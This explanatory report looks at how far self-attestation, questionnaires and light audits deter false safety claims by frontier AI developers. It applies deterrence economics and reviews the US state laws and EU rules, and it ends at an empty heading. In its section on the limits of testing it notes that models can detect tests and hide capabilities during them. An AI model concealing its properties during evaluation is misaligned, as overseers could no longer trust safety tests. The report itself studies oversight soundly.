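# Self-attestation, questionnaires and light audits of AI developers' safety claims: how far they deter

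## What is a light check on an AI developer's safety claims?

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) regularly make safety claims, which are statements about their models' risks, their safeguards or their own safety practice. Legislators use these claims when they decide what to regulate, and business customers use them when they choose a supplier. The most consequential claims come from frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. Many of them have published a safety framework, a set of rules for assessing and limiting severe risks such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) reports that twelve companies had a framework in May 2025.

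A light check on a safety claim relies mainly on the company's own word. The company signs a statement, fills in a questionnaire, or gives documents to an outside reviewer for a few weeks. Researchers have asked for firmer checks for years. In *Toward Trustworthy AI*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) urged developers to move from general principles to claims that outsiders can verify. Governments have recently taken up the idea. In September 2026, six technology companies signed a White House accord that includes external auditors, though it is voluntary and carries no penalties, according to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*. In November, a report prepared under an order from California's governor recommended mandatory independent testing, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

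### What outsiders cannot see

Suppose a frontier developer claims, "We tested this model for help with biological weapons before release and followed our own release rule." Under that rule, testers attempt exercises related to biological weapons before each release, some with the model and some with only an internet search. If the group with the model does better by more than a set margin, the company holds back the release until it has added safeguards. A customer who reads the announcement and uses the finished model still cannot see what the testers tried, how the company chose the margin, or what managers knew when they approved the release.

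Published material rarely fills the gap. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) considers a claim similar to the invented one, that outside testers found no "uplift" above a threshold. Uplift is how much more a person can do with the model than without it. To judge the claim, a reader would need the test protocol, the threshold and the reasons for it, and the scope of the tests. The paper finds that developers almost never publish the protocol or the reasons for the threshold.

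A wider survey, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), supports this. It scored 13 companies on how much they disclose about their flagship models. The average was 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier, though part of the drop may be due to changes in the index, since the researchers had rewritten many of the indicators and added new companies. The findings on safety tests do not depend on the comparison between years. Companies tended to disclose that they had evaluated risks but said little about their methods, often too little for an outsider to repeat the work.

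Some of this secrecy has a good reason. A full account of a biological weapons test could help someone build such a weapon, and Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, accept that developers should keep many details confidential. They conclude that publishing more cannot solve the problem by itself, and that independent experts need access to the confidential evidence. Homewood and colleagues note that even within the company, directors, senior managers and staff on other projects may not know whether it follows its framework. The person who signs the invented claim may therefore be relying on somebody else's word.

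### From a signature to an intensive audit

Checks on such a claim form a single scale, ordered by how much the checker relies on what the company says.

Self-attestation is the lightest check. A company formally states that it meets a requirement, and the recipient accepts the statement without independent evidence. For the invented claim, the checker receives one signed sentence, and everything in it could be false. The company may have run no test, tested an earlier version, or tested only after the launch. It may also have seen a result above its own margin and released the model anyway. The signature does establish who made the claim and on what date.

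A questionnaire check is a set of questions from a regulator, customer or outside body, which the company answers in its own words. The questions cover, for example, which version the company tested and when, who ran the tests, what margin it set, and who approved the release. The checker can compare the answers with one another and with later events, and can spot evasion more easily than in a one-line statement. The company could still make up its answers or, more subtly, select what it reports. *Position: AI Governance Needs ISO-like Interoperability Protocols* (2026) describes the bias that arises when developers disclose favourable figures, omit unfavourable ones or run evaluations on unrepresentative tests. The invented developer could truthfully report that its testers got little help from the model, and leave out a later round in which more skilled testers got a good deal of help.

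A light audit is a short review by an outsider who relies mainly on documents and statements from the company. The auditor would read the safety framework, the test report and the release checklist, and might interview a few senior people. In the most minimal version that Homewood and colleagues describe, the reviewer sees only high-level material such as organisation charts, board minutes and signed statements by management, and the company tells the public only that a review took place. Some light audits also include a few weeks of testing of the model, as at the lowest of the four AI Assurance Levels, which Brundage and colleagues proposed to rate how much confidence an audit of a frontier developer gives. Even with this testing, they write, auditors at that level take the company's statements "largely at face value".

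A light auditor could notice that the test report is missing or dated after the release, or that the model gives dangerous answers under standard tests. The auditor could not tell whether staff completed a checklist before the release or just before the visit. Interviews may not help much, because employees may hold back if they fear retaliation or if their pay depends on the company's success. Homewood and colleagues treat this self-censorship as a significant limit on outside reviews. The auditor's position can also be awkward. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who worked on the state's new laws on AI auditors, pointed out to Jefferson Public Radio, in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), that evaluators sign contracts with the companies whose products they evaluate.

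An intensive audit lasts months or longer, but the more important difference from a light check is that the auditor draws conclusions from evidence gathered firsthand. To check the invented claim, the auditor would rerun a sample of the biological tests, read the records of the release decision, interview staff in several departments, and confirm that the model in the test report is the one on sale. Brundage and colleagues give a sample conclusion for such an audit that nearly matches the claim: the auditors reproduced the company's evaluations and "confirmed the release gate was followed for this deployment".

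A claim that passes a light audit could still be false. The auditor works from samples, assuming that they are representative and that the company is not actively deceiving anyone, so a company that hid a problem patiently and carefully might escape detection. A finding can also be true but misleading. Frontier developers keep many versions of a model, and a careful audit of the flagship product may miss a riskier version that the company built for one customer. An engineer may also later relax a filter or connect the model to a new tool, which can change its risks without changing the model itself. The invented claim would remain accurate in both cases, because it covers only one model on one date.

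### An answer, a true answer and a safe model

A completed form shows that a company answered the questions, but this may be very weak evidence that the answers are true, and even true answers may be very weak evidence that the model is safe. The form can still give the impression that someone has established the model's safety.

The regulator can easily tell whether the company answered by checking whether it has the form. Transparency scores mostly measure this. IBM's score of 95 out of 100 in the index by Wan and colleagues, the highest in the index's history, reflects how much IBM disclosed, not how safe its models are. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, observe that a company may satisfy the letter of a law through self-attestation while outsiders have no good way to check the underlying claim. They call a claim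 "fragile" if no independent party can reproducibly check it, or if the evidence does not support the company's conclusion. A fragile claim may still be true, since the invented developer may have tested its model with great care but be unable to show it.

Someone has to compare the answer with what happened to find out whether it is true. Homewood and colleagues use the term compliance review for an outside assessment of whether a company followed its own safety framework. An adequacy review assesses whether the framework and the way the company applies it are good enough to control the risk. A company can pass a compliance review but fail an adequacy review. For example, if the invented developer set its margin so high that no model would ever exceed it, the developer would follow its release rule without protecting anyone.

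A reviewer will also struggle to find a breach when a promise is worded so vaguely that it permits almost anything. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, described the risk thresholds in the first version of its framework as "speculative". Anthropic, the developer of Claude, wrote in its framework that it "may" ask outside experts for input before final decisions. Homewood and colleagues cite both examples and suggest that companies replace such optional clauses with commitments that state what the company will do and under what condition.

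Whether the model is safe is harder still to establish, even with honest testing. Testers can show that a model has a dangerous capability by getting dangerous help from it, but failing to get such help does not show that the capability is absent. As Seth and Sankarapu explain, a model that hides a property during a test leaves the same record as a model that never had it. This is a practical concern because models can now tell some tests from ordinary use and change their behaviour accordingly, a finding that Vishwarupe and colleagues take from the 2026 International AI Safety Report. Seth and Sankarapu still consider testing often adequate for narrower and less dangerous properties, such as bias or robustness against specified faults.

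A company could also skip its test, lie about it, and release a model that happens to be harmless. The check would still have failed to deter that company. A check deters if it leads a developer to run the test it said it would run and follow the rule it published. How much the public gains from that honesty depends on how good the test and the rule are.

### Error, fraud and two kinds of deterrence

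A false safety claim can be an unintended error or a fraud. It is an error if an engineer tests the March version of the model, the company releases the April version, and nobody notices that the announcement no longer fits the product. It is fraud if an executive signs the announcement knowing that the testers never finished. Brundage and colleagues use the same distinction to describe their two lower levels of audit, which may detect errors but are less likely to detect deliberate deception.

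Many real cases probably fall between the engineer and the executive. Managers who want to meet a launch date may press a safety team to narrow a test or approve it early. Brundage and colleagues regard this conflict of interest as built into self-assessment. The developer's final statement can be wrong even if no one set out to deceive.

The difference between a lie and a mistake matters because a threat can only influence a choice. A penalty for false statements gives an executive a reason not to sign a claim they know is false. It can't deter a mistake nobody has noticed, though it may persuade the company to compare version numbers before anyone signs. If claims become more accurate after a regulator introduces a signed statement, the improvement may have come from careless companies, while dishonest ones carried on as before.

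Deterrence comes in two forms. Specific deterrence is the effect of a check on the later behaviour of the party that was checked. General deterrence is the effect that the possibility of a check has on everyone who might face one. For example, a regulator might ask the invented developer for its records and discover that the test covered the wrong version. It would be specific deterrence if the developer then tested the right version next time, and general deterrence if a competitor heard about the case and went through its own records.

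In most fields, the two effects fall largely on different people. A tax office, for example, can examine a small share of taxpayers and hope to deter the rest. There are so few frontier developers that a regulator could send the same questions to all of them every year. Each company would then be reacting to its last check while preparing for its next one, which would make the two effects hard to separate in any data.

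Expecting a review may be enough to change a developer's behavior. Homewood and colleagues cite research in which employees tended to improve their performance when they expected an audit, and Brundage and colleagues suggest that developers who expect an independent review may invest in stronger safeguards earlier. But the research was not about AI developers, and Brundage and colleagues are making a prediction. Both also concern reviews by an outsider, which are a much stronger prompt than signing a statement that nobody will ever follow up.

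### Uses besides deterrence

A light check may be worth having even where it deters nobody, because it gives regulators information. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes a dilemma in which acting too early may entrench rules that do not work, while waiting may leave the public exposed. California's law on frontier AI is meant to ease this dilemma by having companies disclose their risk practices and the evidence behind them, while government bodies gain powers to verify companies' claims. Even poor answers have some value for this purpose. If most developers give the date of their biological tests and one leaves the line blank, the regulator knows which developer to follow up with.

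Outside questions also prompt companies to question their own staff. An executive who must sign a statement that the company tested its model for biological weapons risks has a reason to ask the team whether it did, and a board that seldom hears about such tests may see the answer. The effect may be stronger when a reviewer visits in person. Homewood and colleagues cite evidence that employees sometimes tell reviewers about problems they had not raised with senior management. They also recommend that companies do an internal review before the outside one, so that staff can find and fix faults first.

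Finally, a light check keeps the developer's answer on file. Americans for Responsible Innovation object in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California's law has no systematic way to verify compliance and leaves enforcement to press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. If one of these turns up evidence that contradicts a developer's claim, the attorney general can compare it with the developer's dated statement. A large developer that made a materially false statement about its compliance faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

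*Position* proposes that developers and auditors attach cryptographic hashes to the evidence behind a claim, which could make the record harder to dispute. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file produces a different code. If the invented developer lodged the hash of its test report on the day it made its claim, it could not replace the report with a better one unnoticed after an accident. The hash would prove that the report is the original one, but not that anyone ran the tests.

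## Why would a check that rarely looks inside a company deter anything?

A company that could probably get away with a breach may still decide against it if being caught would do it enough harm. Economists have built on this idea since Gary Becker's 1968 essay, which described breaking a rule as a choice under risk like any other. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), a later printing of that essay, assumes that a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what the person could get by using the same time and resources in another way. Expected utility is the value of each possible outcome to the person, weighted by its probability. Offenders in this account have the same basic motives as everyone else but face different gains and losses.

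In 1972 Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo applied the same reasoning to income tax. In their model, a taxpayer knows their true income, chooses how much to declare, and may be audited. If the taxpayer cares only about the average result, hiding a dollar pays when the tax on it exceeds the chance of an audit times the charge that follows one. With a tax of 30 cents and a charge of 60 cents, cheating pays unless the tax office audits at least half of all returns. A safety claim is more like a tax return than a burglary, because the authority starts with a statement from the party it wants to check.

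### When a breach pays

For a company, the model needs three quantities. The detection probability, p, is the chance that someone discovers a breach and acts on it. F is the total loss that follows, including fines, legal costs, damages and lost customers. C is what the company saves through the breach. A risk-neutral company, one that cares about the average result and ignores how widely results vary, complies when

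p × F > C

Suppose the invented developer has promised to finish testing for biological weapons risks before release. Skipping the tests would let it launch early and save $10 million, but discovery would cost it $50 million. The break-even detection probability is therefore 10 divided by 50, or 20%. If the regulator relies on a questionnaire that exposes 5% of such breaches, the expected cost of discovery is only $2.5 million. Skipping the tests leaves the developer $7.5 million ahead on average, so the questionnaire doesn't deter it.

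Now add a 10% chance that an employee reports the breach and a 10% chance that a random audit finds it. If the three chances are independent, the developer escapes all of them with probability 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90, or about 77%. The detection probability is therefore about 23%, the expected loss is $11.5 million, and the breach no longer pays. Without the questionnaire, the other two would give 19% and an expected loss of $9.5 million, which is slightly too little. The questionnaire that was useless alone tips the decision here. I chose these figures to fall near the threshold

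, but the point is general: a weak check is worth most where other checks have already brought a company close to complying.

The result depends heavily on the individual chances of detection being independent. They may not be, because a developer that hides a breach well may hide it from everyone. The more the breaches that employees would report overlap with those an auditor would find, the lower the combined chance of detection. If they overlap completely, it is only 10%, the larger of the individual chances.

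The regulator could instead raise the loss. With the questionnaire alone, F would have to exceed $200 million. Becker showed that this is the cheapest way to deter risk-neutral offenders, because detection uses up public money while a fine only transfers money. Taken literally, his argument supports cutting detection almost to zero and raising the fine to match.

There are limits to how far large penalties can make up for rare checks. Heyes (2000), in *Implementing Environmental Regulation*, a survey of research on pollution rules, notes that the law often caps penalties, and that severe penalties can look capricious when officials rarely use them. A company also cannot pay more than it owns, so a start-up worth $50 million loses no more from a $200 million penalty than from a $50 million one. Some large companies put their riskiest work into subsidiaries with few assets.

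Higher penalties also make concealment more worthwhile. Suppose a developer could spend $1 million on covering its tracks and cut the detection probability from 5% to 4%. With $200 million at stake, this would reduce its expected loss by $2 million. With $50 million at stake, it would save only $500,000, less than the concealment would cost. Heyes describes factories that could set up clean but useless areas so that an inspector is less likely to sample the dirty one. An earlier paper, *Environmental Enforcement When 'Inspectability' Is Endogenous* (Heyes, 1994), uses a model to show that more frequent inspections may push companies towards equipment that is harder to inspect, while more thorough inspections push them towards more transparent equipment. If AI developers respond similarly, a regulator may learn more from one careful look at the test records than from the same short questionnaire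 every quarter.

Deterrence also depends on a company's attitude to risk. A 5% chance of losing $200 million and a 20% chance of losing $50 million have the same average loss, but a risk-averse company would fear the first more, while a risk-seeking one would fear the second more. Becker cites the common view among judges that certainty of punishment deters more than severity, and early statistics on seven serious crimes that usually supported it. In his model, this implies that offenders like risk, but it is unclear whether executives at AI companies do.

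A single check will also deter some companies but not others, because some save more by breaking the rule. That saving can change within one company, since a delay costs more when a competitor is about to launch. Once a company has decided to break a rule, how far it goes depends on how much the penalty rises with each further step. If the penalty is the same for skipping one test as for skipping ten, a developer that skips one has no financial reason to run the other nine.

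### Whether to lie

Self-attestation requires a company to decide what to do and then what to say about it. The hypothetical developer can run the tests, skip them and admit it, or skip them and sign a statement that it ran them.

False-statement liability adds a penalty, L, for lying. If discovery of the breach also exposes the lie, the expected cost of lying is p × (F + L). The developer prefers running the tests to lying when this exceeds the tests' $10 million cost. Since the developer pays L only if the lie is discovered, L must be very large where detection is rare.

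| Detection probability | Expected loss without a penalty for lying | Extra penalty needed to make lying cost $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $2.5 million | $150 million |
| 10% | $5 million | $50 million |
| 15% | $7.5 million | $16.7 million |
| 19% | $9.5 million | $2.6 million |

A fine of around a million dollars, the maximum per violation under the California law, would therefore deter the breach in this example only if other losses were already close to deterring it.

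False-statement liability can still matter when a company breaks a voluntary promise. The breach itself may carry no legal penalty, but the regulator can then punish the company for signing a false statement. Having the statement on file may also make detection more likely.

The extra penalty for lying doesn't deter a company from breaching its framework openly. If admitting the breach would cost the developer only $4 million, and lying would cost more, it will skip the tests and say so. The regulator will then know about the breach, but the model still won't have been tested.

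### A lower penalty for owning up

Regulators often reduce penalties for companies that report their own breaches. Kaplow and Shavell (1994) explain why this can make sense in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*. The authority doesn't have to spend money detecting those who come forward, and they swap an uncertain penalty for a certain one, which helps anyone who dislikes risk.

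The discount need not weaken deterrence if the regulator sets it carefully. Suppose that, with all three checks operating, a developer that hides a breach expects to lose $11.5 million. The regulator offers any developer that reports its own breach a settlement costing $11 million in total. A developer that would save $10 million by skipping the tests still runs them. A developer that would save $15 million skips them with or without the offer, but now reports the breach because it expects to lose $0.5 million less than by hiding it.

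With the questionnaire alone, the developer expects to lose only $2.5 million by hiding that it skipped the tests, so it will admit this only if the penalty for admitting is lower. But it would accept a $2 million penalty to save the $10 million that the tests cost. To get companies to run the tests, and to report honestly when they don't, the regulator must set the penalty for an admitted breach above the cost of the tests but below the expected loss from lying. This is impossible when the expected loss from lying is less than the cost of the tests.

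Too large a discount for confessing can remove existing deterrence. Even with all three checks operating, the developer will skip the tests and confess if an admission costs only $5 million. *Profitable Misconduct* (Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer, 2025) shows that where deterrence of corporate crime is weak, discounts for self-reporting or for having a compliance programme can make misconduct more profitable and increase the harm it does.

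A penalty for admitted breaches can also be too heavy. Heyes describes a model by Livernois and McKenna in which a factory's pollution control machine comes unplugged, perhaps by accident. A factory that reports the fault must plug the machine back in. If the fine for the fault is too high, factories keep quiet and more machines stay unplugged. Similarly, an AI developer that discovers after release that it tested the wrong version may leave the untested version on sale if the penalty for admitting the mistake is heavy.

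### Closer attention for past offenders

In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington tried to explain why American companies seemed to obey pollution rules more often than the simple model predicts. According to *Regulatory Dealing*, a 1999 paper by Heyes and Rickman, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rarely pursued the violations it saw, and the expected penalty when it did was small compared with the cost of compliance, yet companies complied much of the time. Heyes, citing Harrington, reports that Connecticut officials recorded about 800 violations in an average year and imposed penalties in only 21 cases, averaging $221 each.

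Harrington argues that rare checks can deter because a company may fear later scrutiny more than today's fine. In his model, the regulator puts companies into two groups, one it inspects rarely and fines lightly, and one it inspects more often and fines heavily. A company in the first group moves to the second if inspectors find it in breach. To get back, it must pass an inspection there, and even then its return may be left to chance.

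*An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) tested this model on 114 students. In one version, complying cost 200 experimental dollars per round. Students in the first group faced a 20% chance of inspection and a fine of 50, while those in the second faced a 50% chance and a fine of 300. A student who passed an inspection in the second group had a 90% chance of returning to the first. Even in the second group, the expected fine was 150, less than the cost of complying, so a student who considered only one round at a time would cheat in both groups.

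A student who looked further ahead would do better by complying in the second group. Each round had a 90% chance of leading to another. The model's equations give an expected total cost of 1,500 for cheating forever in the second group, compared with about 877 for complying there until release and cheating again after returning to the first group. The prospect of lighter treatment makes compliance worthwhile even though the fine alone does not. Economists call this effect enforcement leverage.

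The students followed the prediction only roughly. The model predicts 100% compliance in the closely watched group and zero in the other, but the students complied 63% and 11% of the time. Cason and Gangadharan conclude that people tend to choose the more profitable course, but not always. They also cite two studies of real companies. In the American pulp and paper industry, inspectors returned more often for a quarter or two after finding a violation, as the model assumes. Among Canadian petroleum storage sites, inspections deterred later violations, but only slightly.

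For AI developers, this suggests that a questionnaire could deter more if a bad answer led to an intensive audit. But the model also predicts that companies with middling compliance costs will cheat while they are in the lightly watched group, so a clean record may only mean that nobody has looked. Deterrence also depends on how much companies care about future rounds. If each round in the experiment had only a 40% chance of leading to another, cheating in the second group would cost 250 and complying until released from it would cost about 267, so cheating would be cheaper. Similarly, a developer that cares mostly about beating a competitor this year may not worry much about later audits.

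*Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted* (Raymond, 1999) finds that Harrington's result depends heavily on the assumptions that companies are identical and that their compliance costs are known. *Regulatory Dealing* explains compliance differently: the regulator overlooks some breaches in return for compliance elsewhere. Suppose compliance costs a company $15 million at each of two plants and the maximum fine is $10 million per plant. If the regulator always fines, the company breaches at both. If the regulator ignores one plant in exchange for compliance at the other, the company spends $15 million to avoid $20 million in fines. The same deal would reduce compliance at a company that would have complied at both plants anyway.

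The puzzle may also be smaller than it seems, because official figures can overstate compliance. Heyes points out that regulators usually label a company compliant because they have failed to show otherwise. He cites a 1979 estimate by the General Accounting Office, which audits the US government, that only 3% of the pollution sources officially in full compliance with air pollution limits actually complied.

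### When silence is telling

Companies also face pressure from customers, who can draw conclusions from what a company leaves out. Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, both from 1981, develop this argument. In Milgrom's model of selling, buyers expect any information the seller withholds to be unfavourable.

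Suppose five developers have safeguards that block 90%, 70%, 50%, 30% and 10% of dangerous requests. Each can prove its own figure at no cost. If nobody publishes, customers assume the average, 50%. The two best developers gain by publishing, which leaves three silent developers with an average of 30%. The developer at 50% now gains by publishing, and customers lower their estimate of the remaining two to 20%. The developer at 30% then publishes, and everyone can infer that the last one has the worst safeguards.

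Customers can learn from a company's silence only if published figures must be true. If the worst developer can safely claim 90%, so can all the others, and customers learn nothing from a claim or a silence. A blank answer on a questionnaire is informative only when a false answer would hurt the company more than a blank one. Liability for false statements can help, as a warranty does, because it puts a company at little risk if its claim is true and at more risk if it is false. If false claims are rarely detected, though, that difference may be too small to matter.

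The argument has other conditions that are hard to meet. Customers must know that the developer has a result to publish, since otherwise silence might mean it never ran the test. They must notice the omission and care about it, and the developer must be able to prove its figure without revealing dangerous details. The low transparency scores that Wan and colleagues found suggest that at least some of these conditions fail in the market for AI models. A regulator can meet the first by requiring every developer to state whether it ran a given test, provided, again, that a false answer has serious consequences for the developer.

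### What companies believe and what they know

A company can act only on its own estimate of the chance of being caught. If the invented developer wrongly believes that the questionnaire exposes 25% of breaches, it expects a breach to cost it $12.5 million, so it runs the tests. Shimshack and Ward (2002), who studied water pollution from American pulp and paper mills, note that a regulator may gain credibility with every company by punishing one. But a developer that has sent in weak answers for three years without getting a follow-up question has good reason to lower its estimate.

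The simple model also assumes that a company will lie whenever lying pays. Heyes reports that statistical models of self-reporting still predict some honest reports when enforcement is set to zero, and that the character of top managers may affect how honestly a company reports. Honesty can also be in a company's own interest. If the invented developer's staff would resign over a lie, and replacing them would cost $8 million, lying would cost an expected $10.5 million even with the questionnaire alone, so the developer would do better to run the tests. But threats may weaken such motives. Heyes describes a theory that people become less willing to do something voluntarily as others try harder to force them.

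A penalty large enough to deter a company's owners may have little effect on the manager who signs the attestation. A manager who decides to skip a test may receive a bonus for launching on time, while shareholders pay the penalty years later. Admati and colleagues show that managers' pay contracts often undermine enforcement, including enforcement aimed at the managers themselves.

The model is least useful when the company does not know that its claim is false. Suppose the invented developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its staff tested the wrong version, and correcting the mistake would cost $10 million. All three checks operate, and the company is liable for honest errors as well as lies. Searching for the mistake and correcting it if found would replace a 10% chance of an expected $11.5 million loss with a 10% chance of a $10 million cost. That would save only about $150,000 on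 average, so the developer would not pay more than that for a search. If the law punishes only deliberate falsehoods, the developer has no financial reason to search.

A company may even have a reason to avoid looking for its own violations. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues, 2002) describes a common concern that companies avoid auditing their own environmental performance because regulators could use the findings against them. The EPA responded by lowering its punitive fines for companies that promptly disclose and correct the violations they find. A similar reduction could encourage an AI developer to recheck its test records, but it would have to be small enough that the developer still preferred to test the right version the first time.

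## What must AI developers attest today, and what does a false answer cost them?

California has required the largest AI developers to publish safety claims since January 2026. New York and Illinois will require the same, and Illinois will also require a yearly independent audit starting in 2028. No US law yet in force makes a developer hire an auditor to check its safety claims. In the European Union (EU), officials can send developers written questions and fine them for wrong answers. For a company with a yearly turnover of $40 billion, the highest fine for one false statement is $1 million in California and $1.2 billion in the EU.

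### Published claims in California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53*, 2025). It applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but most of its duties fall only on "large frontier developers", those with yearly revenue above $500 million.

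The statute text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it. When the developer releases a new model or substantially changes an old one, it must also publish a report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The law lists expert help with a biological weapon as an example, so it covers the invented developer's claim. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally.

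These documents work as self-attestations, but no executive has to sign them. An early version of SB 1047, a bill that never became law, would have required developers without a safety exemption to file a yearly certificate of compliance, signed under penalty of perjury by the chief technology officer or someone more senior (California Legislature, *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). Because perjury is a crime that the signer commits personally, the certificate would have put some of the risk on the manager who decides whether to skip a test, whereas a fine under SB 53 falls on the company.

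SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements by any frontier developer about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. It also bans large developers from misleading anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so honesty alone may not be enough. If the invented developer's staff had tested the wrong version, a court might find it unreasonable that nobody had checked before the announcement. The law may therefore give companies some reason to look for their own mistakes.

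SB 53 sets fines only for large developers, so a smaller company that lied about the risks of its frontier model would break the law but face no fine under it. A large developer may also legally abandon an inconvenient promise by changing its framework, if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The invented developer could drop the biological tests from its framework instead of secretly skipping them. The public would learn of the change, but the tests would still not happen.

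The law doesn't provide for routine inspections. The Office of Emergency Services reviews reports of serious incidents, and employees can report violations to the attorney general, who alone can sue for the fine. Companies may black out trade secrets and security details in what they publish but must keep the full versions for five years, which could help the attorney general later. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues conclude in *Trust but Verify* that California still needs to strengthen its ability to evaluate models and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

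A violation costs a large developer up to $1 million, depending on severity. The maximum was once $10 million. According to a California Legislature analysis of the bill, the amendments that lowered the maximum also added the exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its text, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, closely follows California's law, including the ban on false statements and the exception to it. But New York gives its officials a more active role. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will receive the summaries of internal risks, and developers must get the office's agreement to use a schedule other than quarterly. The office can also write rules that require more reporting. Developers must report serious incidents within 72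 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

Under New York's RAISE Act, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. These limits were originally $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

New York also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement at least every two years. The law lists the company's names, addresses, major owners and contact people as contents of the statement, but not its safety practices. A company that files false information can face a penalty of $1,000 for each day the information goes uncorrected, or $365,000 over a year. This penalty is separate from the one for false safety claims.

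Illinois has gone further than either state. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) also takes effect in January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and obtain an audit begin a year later. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification. Each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year, according to National Law Review. The auditor must have expertise in frontier model safety and no financial conflict of interest, and must assess the company's internal controls and judge whether the company substantially complies with the law. The law requires a developer to follow its own framework, so the audit should cover whether it did.

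The audit could still be fairly light, depending on what the auditor may see. LegiScan's summary, *IL SB0315* (2026), lists rules on auditors' access among the bill's provisions. Lawyers' accounts differ on how much of the result others will see. National Law Review describes a public summary and a redacted report, both of which also go to the state. A comparison of the three state laws by the legal publisher Mondaq describes a public summary and a copy of the report that officials can request.

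Illinois sets the same fines as New York for safety violations, including a failure to obtain the audit, and for false disclosure statements. It also has a similar ban on false safety claims, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

The laws may already have influenced what companies write. Mondaq reports that on the day the Illinois House passed SB 315, OpenAI endorsed the bill and released a Frontier Governance Framework designed to align with all three states' requirements. But a company can rewrite a document more easily than it can change how it tests models.

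### Written questions from Brussels

The EU's AI Act relies more on documents that officials can request. Developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) must keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training data. If a model could cause large-scale harm, which the law calls systemic risk, its developer must also test it, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. These duties took effect in August 2025, with a transition period for models already on sale. The European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026.

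Developers can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that the code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and that its signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. Signatories must still meet their legal duties. The safety chapter requires a developer to write a framework that states who is responsible for managing systemic risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four such responsibilities: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. If a claim later proves false, this record could help officials work out who should have known.

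Under *Article 91*, the European Commission may request a developer's documentation and any further information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. People with authority to represent the company must supply the answers. Lawyers may answer on the company's behalf, but the company remains fully responsible for their answers.

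The European Commission's text of *Article 101* caps the fine at 3% of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same cap applies to a breach of the duties themselves. The Commission must find that the company acted intentionally or negligently, so a careless error can be punishable, as in California, but the EU rule also expressly covers incomplete answers. The invented developer could face a fine if it reported a test that went well and negligently left out a later one that went badly.

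The Commission first used these powers in August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes one set of requests to more than 30 companies about copyright and summaries of training data, and another set about safety and security. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) that the Commission wanted to know how companies prevent people or AI from stealing their models. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor models after release. Virkkunen did not name the recipients but said they included some developers of the most advanced models.

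Mondaq calls the requests legally binding, and Article 91 obliges companies to supply the information, but ignoring the first letter may have only mild consequences. The lawyer Andreas Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the letters of 24 August were titled "Simple request for information". Euractiv reports that a company risks a fine for not replying only after the Commission sends a second request. A false answer to the first letter, however, already puts the company at risk of a fine. A developer with something to hide may therefore prefer not to reply at first, though its silence would show the Commission where to investigate.

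The Commission can also check the answers by evaluating a model itself, and it can require corrective measures or, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU, as Mondaq explains. In summer 2026 its AI Office, which enforces these rules, gained 38 staff and a confidential channel for whistleblowers, according to the Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*.

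### Auditors without mandatory audits

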